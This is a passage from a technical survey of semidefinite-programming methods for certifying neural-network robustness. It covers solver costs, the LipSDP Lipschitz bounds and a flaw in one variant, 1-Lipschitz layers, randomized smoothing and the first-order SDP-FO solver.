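where the Aₖ are the constraint matrices, R measures the distance from the path, and G is an n-by-n scaling matrix computed from the current X and the dual matrix S. If X already satisfies the constraints, the step must not disturb them, so ⟨Aⱼ, ΔX⟩ = 0 for every j. Substituting the formula for ΔX gives m linear equations in the m unknowns Δyₖ:

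Σₖ HⱼₖΔyₖ = −⟨Aⱼ, R⟩,  with Hⱼₖ = ⟨Aⱼ, GAₖG⟩.

An inequality constraint adds a slack variable, which changes only the diagonal of H.

If the constraint matrices have no special structure, computing GAₖG for all of them takes on the order of mn³ operations. The inner products that fill H take m²n². Solving the equations by Cholesky factorization, which factors H into a triangular matrix and its transpose, takes m³. Factoring X and S and computing G adds n³. The solver needs memory for n² entries of each matrix and m² entries of H.

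*RepLAB* (2019), which describes software for representation theory and its use in SDPs, gives the same two memory terms. It also reports that factoring H dominates the running time when m is much larger than n, and that work on the n-by-n matrices usually dominates otherwise. This rule leaves out the time needed to fill H, which depends heavily on the form of the constraints.

The number of steps matters less than the time each one takes. Monteiro bounds the number of steps at order √n·L for short-step methods, where L is the number of times that μ must halve. Methods that take longer steps have worse theoretical bounds but need fewer steps in practice. Chiu and Zhang (2024), in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, put the usual number at 50 to 100. If each step takes time of order n³, the total is therefore of order n³·⁵ in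 theory, but close to a constant times n³ in practice.

Solving the equations iteratively, without storing H, can reduce a step to n³ time and n² memory. But Chiu and Zhang (2024) explain that G becomes ill-conditioned near the solution, where the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue grows like 1/μ. In the two-by-two example, the ratio is 20 at μ = 0.1 and 200 at μ = 0.01. Without a preconditioner to correct for this, iterative methods stall at coarse accuracy, around μ = 0.01. General-purpose solvers such as MOSEK and SeDuMi therefore form the equations and factor them directly. The equations are dense even if the constraints are sparse, because G is dense.

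### From n³ to n⁶

The 2018 relaxation has three constraints for each hidden neuron: x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x² = xz. The L2 ball and the 1 in the top left corner of the matrix add one constraint each. So m is at most about 3n, and factoring H takes about m³/3 = 9n³ operations.

Filling H would still cost on the order of n⁴ if the solver treated every Aₖ as a full matrix, because mn³ would be 3n⁴ and m²n² would be 9n⁴. The ReLU constraints have a structure that avoids this. Each one involves a product of two linear expressions in the neurons: 1 times x, 1 times x − z, or x times x − z. Let pₖ and qₖ be the coefficient vectors of the two expressions in constraint k. Then Aₖ = (pₖqₖᵀ + qₖpₖᵀ)/2, and multiplying out gives

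Hⱼₖ = ½[(pⱼᵀGpₖ)(qⱼᵀGqₖ) + (pⱼᵀGqₖ)(qⱼᵀGpₖ)].

The solver can collect the vectors into two n-by-m matrices and get all the numbers in brackets from a few matrix products, which take on the order of mn² + m²n operations. With m ≈ 3n, this is again cubic. The ball constraint doesn't have this form because it involves all the squared pixels at once, but it is a single constraint and adds only about n³ operations. The optional limits on hidden neurons do have this form, since they can be written as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, and they raise the number of constraints per neuron from three to four.

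The n⁶ figure applies at a different extreme, where the number of constraints m grows like n². A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so an SDP can have at most that many independent constraints. With m ≈ n²/2, H has about n⁴/4 entries, and the time to factor it grows like n⁶. Chiu and Zhang (2024) state this assumption when they give n⁶ time and n⁴ memory for one step of solving an SDP. They conclude that this limits n to about 200. Their own method reduces these requirements by exploiting low-rank solutions.

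Experiments on other kinds of SDP also show how much m matters. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) ran SeDuMi on matrix completion, which fills in a matrix from some of its entries. The test problems had either 25n or 0.025n² constraints, and SeDuMi ran out of memory at about n = 800 on a workstation with 16 GB. At that size, the formulas give about 20,000 and 16,000 constraints respectively, far more than a verification SDP of the same size would have.

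The verification papers are less explicit about their assumptions. Dathathri and colleagues say interior-point methods take n⁶ time and n⁴ memory for a network with n neurons, without giving the number of constraints. In 2023, Chiu and Zhang also gave n⁶ as the worst-case run time of solvers like MOSEK. Both papers give correct upper bounds for a matrix of that size, but the 2018 relaxation has too few constraints to reach them.

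In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) give a cost of order n³ per iteration, where n is the matrix dimension. This is correct when the number of constraints is proportional to n. However, the relaxation they study also requires every matrix entry to be non-negative, which adds about n²/2 constraints and, by the general count, should bring the cost back to n⁶. They nevertheless report that MOSEK's run time on this relaxation grew cubically with network size. Perhaps the networks were too small for the n⁶ term to dominate.

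Chiu and colleagues (2025) use n³ more loosely, for the total running time of SDP verifiers, and describe both interior-point and low-rank methods as approximately cubic. For an interior-point method, cubic total time is consistent with sparse constraints and a roughly constant number of steps.

Better theory has not removed the cubic term for general SDPs. *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) presents a method that still takes mn² time per iteration in most cases, the time needed to read every constraint matrix in full. This is 3n³ when m = 3n. Verification constraints are mostly zeros and take much less time to read, but the method would still have to work with a dense n-by-n inverse at every step.

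### The arithmetic for particular networks

An MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons has 784 inputs, so its coupling matrix has 985 rows and nearly a million entries. The largest network in the 2025 experiments of Chiu and colleagues, a convolutional classifier for small colour images from CIFAR-10, has 65,546 neurons including inputs and outputs. The table compares these two networks and a 10,000-neuron network, assuming each matrix is stored in full at double precision (eight bytes per number). The figures for the two larger networks are based on round numbers and three constraints per neuron. The factoring times assume a processor that sustains 10¹² operations per second.

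| | 200 hidden neurons | 10,000 neurons | 65,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the coupling matrix | 970,000 | 100 million | 4.2 billion |
| Memory for the coupling matrix | 8 MB | 0.8 GB | 34 GB |
| Constraints | 602 | 30,000 | 195,000 |
| Memory for H | 3 MB | 7 GB | 304 GB |
| Time to factor H once | Under 1 ms | 9 seconds | 41 minutes |
| Memory for H with n²/2 constraints | 1.9 TB | 20,000 TB | 36 million TB |

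At 65,000 neurons, H needs nine times as much memory as the coupling matrix. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would halve the memory for both, but the solver must also store S, G and the changes to X. Adding limits on the hidden neurons would bring the number of constraints to four per neuron and increase H to 541 GB. The coupling matrix alone would not fit on the 32 GB graphics card that Chiu and colleagues used.

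The n⁴ figure greatly overstates the memory needed for verification. In the last row of the table, where the matrix has 985 rows, the worst case is 1.9 TB, but the actual constraints need only about 3 MB. Chiu and Zhang described a matrix of about this size as nearing MOSEK's limit. If the solver uses only the constraints listed above, memory cannot be the reason, so the obstacle is more likely to be time. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues had already used MOSEK to solve SDPs with up to 1,285 rows, taking about 25 minutes per image.

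These estimates are for a single SDP, and each image needs up to nine, one for each wrong class. A sample of 200 images can take 1,800 SDPs, and the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images can take up to 90,000. At 50 steps per SDP, factoring H for 200 images would take about nine days for the 10,000-neuron network and about seven years for the 65,000-neuron one. Real solves take longer because these figures leave out the rest of each step. A verifier can save some of this work by skipping misclassified images and moving on to the next image as soon as certification fails for one wrong class.

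### Preactivation bounds cost extra

A solver can avoid storing the coupling matrix and still take slow steps. Even if its steps are fast, it may depend on preactivation bounds that are slow to compute. Chiu and Zhang describe the complexity of the best triangle relaxation, which solves linear programs for every hidden neuron, as cubic in the number of activations. BM-Full, the stronger version of their SDP verifier, uses the resulting bounds. It replaces the coupling matrix with a thin factor and so never stores the matrix, but it still requires solving the linear programs.

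Measured times do not always follow the cubic rule. In the 2025 experiments, the best triangle relaxation took 75 seconds per image on a fully connected MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, at an L2 radius of 1.0. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 hidden neurons, at a radius of 0.3, it took 0.6 hours. The second network had 24 times as many hidden neurons and took 29 times as long. The comparison isn't clean, since a smaller radius leaves fewer ReLUs unstable and convolutional layers have sparser weights, but it does show that neuron counts alone are a poor guide to run time.

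The limits depend on the image and the radius but not on the wrong class, so the same set can be used for all nine problems for an image. Computing them with the SDP would take two more SDPs per hidden neuron, making the total time grow like n⁴. For 10,000 hidden neurons, at the rate in the table, factoring H alone could take about 100 days per image. This estimate is somewhat high, because computing a limit for an early layer involves only the part of the network below it.

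### The evidence for a limit of 10,000 neurons

Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SDP relaxations remain computationally prohibitive for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. They cite Dathathri and colleagues for the hardware and Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method for the solver. Chiu and colleagues repeat the figure, with the same two citations, in a later paper on affine-image propagation. That paper adds no new measurement, because its main comparison does not include a full SDP verifier.

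The 2025 experiments test the limit but do not place it at 10,000. Chiu and colleagues ran BM-Full on a machine with one V100 graphics card and two Intel Xeon processors. The MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, or 994 neurons counting inputs and outputs, took 0.3 hours per image, or about 60 hours for 200 images. They report no result for the other eight networks, the smallest of which had 5,598 neurons, because the computation would have taken too long.

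In that experiment, the practical limit was between 994 and 5,598 neurons. The result provides little evidence about interior-point methods, which the comparison did not include. A figure of 10,000 is best read as a rule of thumb for the size a research group with ordinary hardware can handle. The arithmetic does not change abruptly at that size. H still fits in a workstation's memory, but each doubling of the network multiplies the factoring time by eight.

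## 2019: one semidefinite program for the whole network's Lipschitz constant

The 2018 relaxation requires a new SDP for every image and every wrong class. It takes less computation to compute the network's Lipschitz constant L once and reuse it for every image. L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the Euclidean distance between two inputs. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bounded L with a single SDP called LipSDP.

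### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Let g(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) be the score of the correct class minus that of a wrong one, and let K be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g. A perturbation of length at most ρ changes g by at most ρK, so throughout the L2 ball

g(x) ≥ g(x̂) − ρK.

If the right-hand side is positive for every wrong class, it certifies the prediction. Once K is known, certifying a new image takes only one pass through the network to compute g(x̂).

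With ten classes, each of the 45 pairs has its own K. Bounding L for the whole vector of scores avoids computing all of them. The difference between two scores is the dot product of that vector with a vector that has one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, and so has length √2. K is therefore at most √2·L, and the certified radius is the lead of the top class over the runner-up, divided by √2·L. If L = 10 and the lead is 3, the radius is 0.21.

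The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most ‖W‖₂, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so L is at most the product of ‖W‖₂ over all the layers. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes this bound as typically far too pessimistic. It would be exact only if each layer sent its most-stretched direction into the most-stretched direction of the next, with no loss at the ReLUs in between. Each mismatch loosens the bound by some factor, and these factors multiply with depth.

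The absolute value shows the problem in one dimension:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The last layer adds the two outputs, which can also stretch distances by √2. The product is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1 because only one of the two ReLUs is on at a time, so the two layers never both stretch distances by √2.

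### The matrix inequality

A network with one hidden layer computes h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and f = W₂h + b₂. For any two inputs, let Δx be their difference and Δh the difference between their hidden outputs. The biases cancel, so the preactivations differ by Δz = W₁Δx.

A straight line through any two points on the graph of a ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. So for each neuron k, Δhₖ = sₖΔzₖ for some sₖ in that range, and therefore

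Δhₖ(Δzₖ − Δhₖ) ≥ 0,

because the left-hand side equals sₖ(1 − sₖ)Δzₖ². The 2018 relaxation has a similar constraint, x(x − z) = 0, but that one describes a single input. A comparison of two inputs only gives an inequality. It also holds for other common activation functions, such as tanh.

The aim is to prove that ‖W₂Δh‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖². Give each neuron a multiplier tₖ ≥ 0, and let T be the matrix with these multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that

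‖W₂Δh‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2ΔhᵀT(W₁Δx − Δh) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δh, including pairs that the network cannot produce. For the pairs that it can produce, the last term is non-negative, so the first two terms must sum to zero or less. That is the desired bound.

The left-hand side is a quadratic form, and it is never positive exactly when the symmetric matrix with block rows

(−L²I, W₁ᵀT) and (TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T)

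has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of this matrix are linear in L² and T, so finding the smallest L² is an SDP. The search is over multipliers, as in the dual problems of the background section, and any T that satisfies the inequality gives a valid L, even if a better one exists.

For the absolute value, let a be the change in x, and let p and q be the changes in ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). With both multipliers equal to 1 and L = 1, the left-hand side is

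(p + q)² − a² + 2p(a − p) + 2q(−a − q) = −(a − p + q)².

This is never positive, so LipSDP proves that L ≤ 1, which is the exact value.

Changing a sign gives the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1, but LipSDP can do no better than 2, the product of the layer norms. The slope inequality applies to each neuron separately, so it allows both slopes to equal 1, although x and −x are never both positive. In general, LipSDP's bound must cover every combination of slopes between 0 and 1, much like the gradient bound of 2018. When all slopes equal 1, the network is the linear map W₂W₁, so LipSDP's bound is never less than ‖W₂W₁‖₂.

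In the first experiments, on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and test accuracy above 97%, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two rival methods. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that it almost matched the true constants, because its bounds were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took as a lower bound on L. With ReLUs, that norm can exceed L, as it does for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Being close to the norm proves that LipSDP's bounds were near the best it could return, but doesn't show how far that best value was from L.

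### Fewer multipliers, and one variant that failed

The same argument extends to deeper networks if we sum the slope inequalities of all the layers. The matrix then has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons, or about n²/2 for n hidden neurons.

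They timed the two smaller variants with MOSEK on a nine-core CPU with 16 GB of memory. These are the times for networks with one hidden layer:

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons multiplied LipSDP-Neuron's running time by 7.2, close to the factor of eight expected if time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier here but cut the running time by at most about half, presumably because its matrix is as large as LipSDP-Neuron's.

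To handle deep networks, the group cut them into pieces, bounded each piece's Lipschitz constant separately and multiplied the bounds. A network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, cut into five-layer pieces, took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the slack that LipSDP was meant to remove. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out that cutting a network by depth also doesn't help with wide layers.

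LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most accurate variant, but it is wrong. Its extra constraints rest on the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. If two neurons have preactivations z₁ and z₂ at the same input, then (z₁, h₁) and (z₂, h₂) are two points on one graph, and the line through them has a slope between 0 and 1. LipSDP needs a different statement, about how each neuron changes between two inputs:

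(Δh₁ − Δh₂)((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLUs. Their preactivations are 0 and 1 at one input, and −1.5 and 0 at the other. The preactivations therefore change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The left-hand side is then −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

The error can produce false certificates. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so when only the pair's multiplier is nonzero, the input drops out of the matrix inequality. The inequality then holds for any L above zero, and LipSDP-Network would certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem is correct when T is diagonal, so LipSDP-Neuron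 and LipSDP-Layer are sound.

### One program per network

LipSDP requires solving one SDP for the whole MNIST test set, or 45 if each pair of classes gets its own Lipschitz constant, compared with up to 90,000 for the 2018 relaxation.

The saving makes the certificates looser because a global constant, like the 2018 gradient bound, cannot use preactivation bounds for a particular image. A network can be nearly flat around every test image and still have a large L.

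### Smaller matrices and local constants

The only nonzero blocks in LipSDP's matrix link a layer to itself or to the next layer. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this pattern in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* to replace the one large semidefinite constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The bound does not change, and the speedup grows with the network's depth.

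*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) went further and processed the layers one at a time. It eliminates the first layer from the matrix inequality, which leaves a condition on a matrix the size of the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. The elimination is exact, but the method is approximate because it fixes each layer's multipliers before moving on, looking only one layer ahead. ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula instead of an SDP. For |x|, ECLipsE gives the exact value of 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives √2, compared with 2 for the layer product.

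The abstract reports speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's running time grows linearly with depth, while its memory use does not grow with depth. Wide layers are still difficult because each SDP is as large as its layer.

In a later paper, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) bound the Lipschitz constant inside one L2 ball around the image. At each layer, they first bound how far every preactivation can move within the ball. If these bounds show that a ReLU cannot switch, its slope is exactly 0 or 1, which tightens the inequality for the layers that follow. For example, around x̂ = 1 with ρ = 0.5, ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(−x) is always off, so the bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) falls from 2 to the correct value of 1. The method needs a new run for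 each image, but one run covers all the wrong classes.

They tested it on random networks with five inputs, two outputs and between 30 and 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, over an L2 ball of radius 1. LipSDP could not finish such networks within an hour unless they were split into ten-layer pieces. The most accurate version of the new method handled whole networks on one core, in times comparable to LipSDP's for the split networks on three cores. Its bound was in some cases more than ten million times tighter, because the random network was almost flat inside the ball. Gains of that size are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on trained image classifiers.

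A more relevant test used an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and a smooth activation similar to the ReLU, trained with a penalty on steep gradients. The product of its layer norms is 236, so even a lead of 10 would certify an L2 radius of only 0.03. Over 20 sampled images, local constants computed on balls of radius up to 0.5 raised the mean certified radius by a factor of 6.14 compared with the layer product. The test did not compare them with LipSDP, so it does not separate the benefit of the SDP from the benefit of working locally.

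Another approach keeps the full matrix but avoids interior-point methods. LipDiff, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, recasts LipSDP as minimizing an eigenvalue, which suits gradient descent in ordinary deep-learning software. An eigenvalue can also be used to correct the bound when the multipliers do not quite satisfy the inequality. With one hidden layer, if the matrix's largest eigenvalue λ is positive, replacing L² by L² + λ(1 + ‖W₁‖₂²) gives a valid bound, because Δh is at most ‖W₁‖₂ times as long as Δx. The correction loosens the bound only slightly if λ is small. In the 2025 experiments by Xu and Sivaranjani, LipDiff gave the loosest bounds on small networks, and on networks of 30 or more layers its bounds were worse than the layer product. They were testing a competitor's method, and more careful tuning might have improved its results.

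### Layers that satisfy the inequality by design

Pauli and colleagues also used the inequality in training, either to penalize a large L or to enforce a chosen limit, but their procedure solves an SDP at every iteration. Later researchers designed layers that are 1-Lipschitz for any parameter values, meaning that they never increase the distance between two inputs. A stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz, so the layer product is 1 and the certified radius is the top class's lead divided by √2.

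One example is the SLL layer of Araujo and colleagues (2023), which computes

y = x − 2WD⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. For a single neuron with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer returns x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|.

LipSDP's slope inequality, with D⁻¹ as the multipliers, proves that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. For two inputs that differ by Δx,

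‖Δy‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4ΔhᵀD⁻¹WᵀΔx + 4ΔhᵀD⁻¹WᵀWD⁻¹Δh.

By the slope inequality, ΔhᵀD⁻¹WᵀΔx is at least ΔhᵀD⁻¹Δh. The entries of D are large enough to make D − WᵀW positive semidefinite, so ΔhᵀD⁻¹WᵀWD⁻¹Δh is at most ΔhᵀD⁻¹Δh. The last two terms therefore sum to at most zero, and ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖. This proof solves this instance of the SDP for every W, so neither training nor certification needs a solver.

Other 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length exactly, instead of the slope inequality. The largest are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). These networks combine orthogonal matrices, image shifts and absolute values, and training moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. The table gives results under L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. "Extra images" are synthetic training images from a diffusion model.

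| Network | Extra images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Verified, ρ = 0.14 | Verified, ρ = 0.28 | Verified, ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | No | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LipNeXt | No | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| SLL | Yes | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

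With extra images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt leads SLL by only about two percentage points at each radius, so the training data seem to matter more than the type of layer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.2% verified accuracy at ρ = 0.14 and 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for ρ = 1 reached 22.4% verified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy.

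These networks are far too large for any SDP verifier, but the method cannot certify a network already trained in the ordinary way. Its certificates also depend on a correct value of L. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to compute ‖W‖₂, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of one well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

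### Randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as two state-of-the-art approaches to certified L2 robustness. Smoothing works with any base classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the noise, the smoothed prediction cannot change within the L2 radius (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 1.16. This is also a Lipschitz certificate because, as Brau and colleagues note, the noise makes Ψ⁻¹ of each class probability (1/σ)-Lipschitz, whatever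 the base classifier. But the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it is probabilistic because sampling gives only estimates of p₁ and p₂. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. They also report that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, so most published evaluations use at most 1,000 test images.

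## 2020: a solver that never stores the matrix, run on GPUs and TPUs

Lipschitz certificates are fast to check but often loose, so it was still useful to solve the 2018 relaxation itself on larger networks. Dathathri and colleagues from DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley did this with a solver called SDP-FO, short for "first-order". It uses only gradients, so unlike an interior-point method, it doesn't need to factor a large system of equations. It works only on the dual problem, which has a few multipliers per neuron, and never forms the coupling matrix. If it runs to the optimum, its bound equals that of the 2018 relaxation.

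### The network as one quadratic

Dathathri and colleagues maximize the lead of the wrong class, φ = fⱼ − fᵢ. This is minus the robustness margin, so an upper bound below zero is a certificate. Let x be a single vector of all N inputs and hidden activations. Each hidden layer k satisfies the 2018 constraints, with the ReLU equation loosened to an inequality:

xₖ ≥ 0,  xₖ ≥ Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  xₖ ⊙ (xₖ − Wₖxₖ₋₁ − bₖ) ≤ 0,

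and every activation also satisfies x² − (l + u)x + lu ≤ 0, where l and u are its limits. Each of these constraints gets a multiplier that must not be negative, and λ denotes the list of all of them.

The Lagrangian is φ plus, for each constraint, the multiplier times the slack, which is the amount by which the constraint is satisfied. When x comes from an allowed input, every slack is non-negative, so the Lagrangian is at least φ. No constraint multiplies more than two activations together, so the Lagrangian is quadratic in x:

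L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)·x + ½xᵀH(λ)x.

The number c, the vector g and the matrix H depend linearly on the multipliers, apart from constant terms.

An L2 ball fits this form directly. It adds the term μ(ρ² − ‖x₀ − x̂‖²), which is also quadratic and has a single multiplier μ ≥ 0. Dathathri and colleagues write out the method for the L-infinity box, but they note that any quadratic input constraint works.

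### From the quadratic to an eigenvalue

The next step is to bound L from above. The limits l and u allow every activation to be rescaled so that it runs from −1 to 1. Stack 1 and x into a vector v with N + 1 entries. Then L = c + ½vᵀMv, where M has g along its first row and column, H in the remaining block and 0 in the top left corner. Since no entry of v exceeds 1 in size, each constraint vᵢ² ≤ 1 can have a multiplier κᵢ ≥ 0 of its own. Adding and subtracting these terms gives

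L = c(λ) + ½Σκᵢvᵢ² − ½vᵀAv,  with A = diag(κ) − M(λ).

The sum is at most ½Σκᵢ. If A is positive semidefinite, the last term cannot be positive, so φ is at most c + ½Σκᵢ. The dual SDP minimizes this bound.

Keeping A positive semidefinite at every step would take too long, so SDP-FO corrects the bound for any negative eigenvalue, as Chiu and Zhang later did. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of A if that is negative, and 0 otherwise. Since the squared length of v is at most N + 1,

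φ ≤ c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ + ½(N + 1)|s|

for all non-negative λ and κ. The solver minimizes the right-hand side. When s is negative, |s| is the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(κ), so the task is to make a largest eigenvalue small. The only constraints left are the signs of the multipliers, and the solver enforces them by setting negative values to zero. Helmberg and Rendl had used an eigenvalue form like this for general SDPs in 2000.

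A single ReLU is enough to try it out. Let x = max(0, z), with z between −1 and 1, and let φ = x − z/2. The true maximum is 0.5, at z = 1 and z = −1. With one multiplier λ for the constraint x² − xz ≤ 0, the matrix A has rows

(κ₀, 0.5, −1), (0.5, κ₁, −λ) and (−1, −λ, κ₂ + 2λ),

and c is zero. Three choices of multipliers give three valid bounds:

| λ | κ₀, κ₁, κ₂ | Smallest eigenvalue of A | Bound on φ |
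|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

SDP-FO would start at the first row, where λ = 0. With that value the solver ignores the ReLU, and the bound of 1.5 comes from setting z = −1 and x = 1. The bound in the last row is exact.

### Eigenvectors from forward and backward passes

Each step requires the smallest eigenvalue of A and its eigenvector. The Lanczos method approximates both well using only products of A with vectors. From a starting vector w, it builds the space spanned by the k vectors w, Aw, ..., Aᵏ⁻¹w. It then finds the unit vector u in this space that minimizes uᵀAu by solving an eigenvalue problem of size k instead of N + 1. Dathathri and colleagues used about 200 iterations for networks with 10,000 activations.

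The products don't require A to be written out. Let vₖ be the part of v that belongs to layer k, and let τₖ be the multipliers for that layer's quadratic ReLU constraints. Leaving the rescaling aside, the part of Mv that belongs to layer k contains

τₖ ⊙ (Wₖvₖ₋₁) + Wₖ₊₁ᵀ(τₖ₊₁ ⊙ vₖ₊₁).

The other terms only multiply vectors entry by entry. The product Wₖvₖ₋₁ is a forward pass through layer k, and multiplying by Wₖ₊₁ᵀ is a backward pass through layer k + 1. In a convolutional network both are convolutions, so the solver doesn't build the weight matrices either. The group wrote the solver in JAX, a Google library that differentiates programs automatically. JAX derives these products from the code for the Lagrangian, and the core of the solver is about 100 lines long.

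Memory is therefore of order kN, which is linear in network size for a fixed k. With 10,000 activations and k = 200, the Lanczos vectors take 16 MB in double precision, compared with 0.8 GB for the coupling matrix.

Forward and backward passes are also the operations that graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) run fastest, because training a network consists almost entirely of them. The group designed SDP-FO for both kinds of chip, but ran all its experiments on a single P100 GPU.

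### The algorithm

```
compute limits l and u for every activation by bound propagation
rescale every activation to run from -1 to 1
λ ← 0
κᵢ ← |gᵢ| for each activation i;  κ₀ ← sum of all |gᵢ|

repeat up to T times:
    define A(v) = κ ⊙ v − M(λ)v         (forward and backward passes)
    v ← unit eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of A, by Lanczos
    s ← min(0, v·A(v))
    f ← c(λ) + ½ Σκᵢ + ½ (N + 1)|s|
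    change λ and κ by one gradient step that lowers f, holding v fixed
    replace every negative entry of λ and κ by 0

s ← min(0, smallest eigenvalue of A, by a full eigendecomposition)
return c(λ) + ½ Σκᵢ + ½ (N + 1)|s|      (a certificate if negative)
```

The gradient step can hold v fixed because v already minimizes vᵀAv over unit vectors, so a small change in v has no first-order effect on f.

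### Stopping early and the approximate eigenvalue

Because SDP-FO works on the dual, it can stop after any step, or as soon as the bound falls below zero. But s must not be larger than the true smallest eigenvalue. Lanczos minimizes uᵀAu over only part of the space, so its estimate of that eigenvalue can be too high but never too low, and the resulting bound can be invalid.

The single ReLU shows how this goes wrong. With λ = 1 and κ = 0, Lanczos started from (1, 0, 0) gives an estimate of 0 after one iteration, and so a bound of 0 on a quantity that can reach 0.5. After two iterations the estimate is −0.44 and the bound is 0.66. The third iteration gives the exact values, −0.5 and 0.75. If the wrong class's lead were x − z/2 − 0.4, it would be positive at z = 1, so the classifier would not be robust. But the first estimate would give a bound of −0.4, which would wrongly certify the classifier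 as robust.

Dathathri and colleagues therefore used Lanczos only to choose the steps, and computed the eigenvalue for their reported bounds with a full eigendecomposition. On one CIFAR-10 network, the Lanczos bounds differed from the exact ones by 0.14 on average, while the average gap between the verified bound and the PGD attack was 0.60. An error of 0.14 could turn a failed proof into a false certificate for an image close to the threshold. According to jax_verify's *SDP Verification* documentation page, the function that evaluates the dual bound in the group's public code uses 30 Lanczos iterations by default and leaves the exact calculation off. A user who calls this function directly has to turn on the exact calculation to get a proof.

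The full eigendecomposition again takes cubic time, but it is done only once per run. It works on all of A, which has as many entries as the coupling matrix. On a large convolutional network it took five minutes, compared with about 0.1 seconds for Lanczos. For even larger networks, where a single decomposition may be infeasible, the group suggests using known high-confidence error bounds for Lanczos.

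### Rounding errors and verified software

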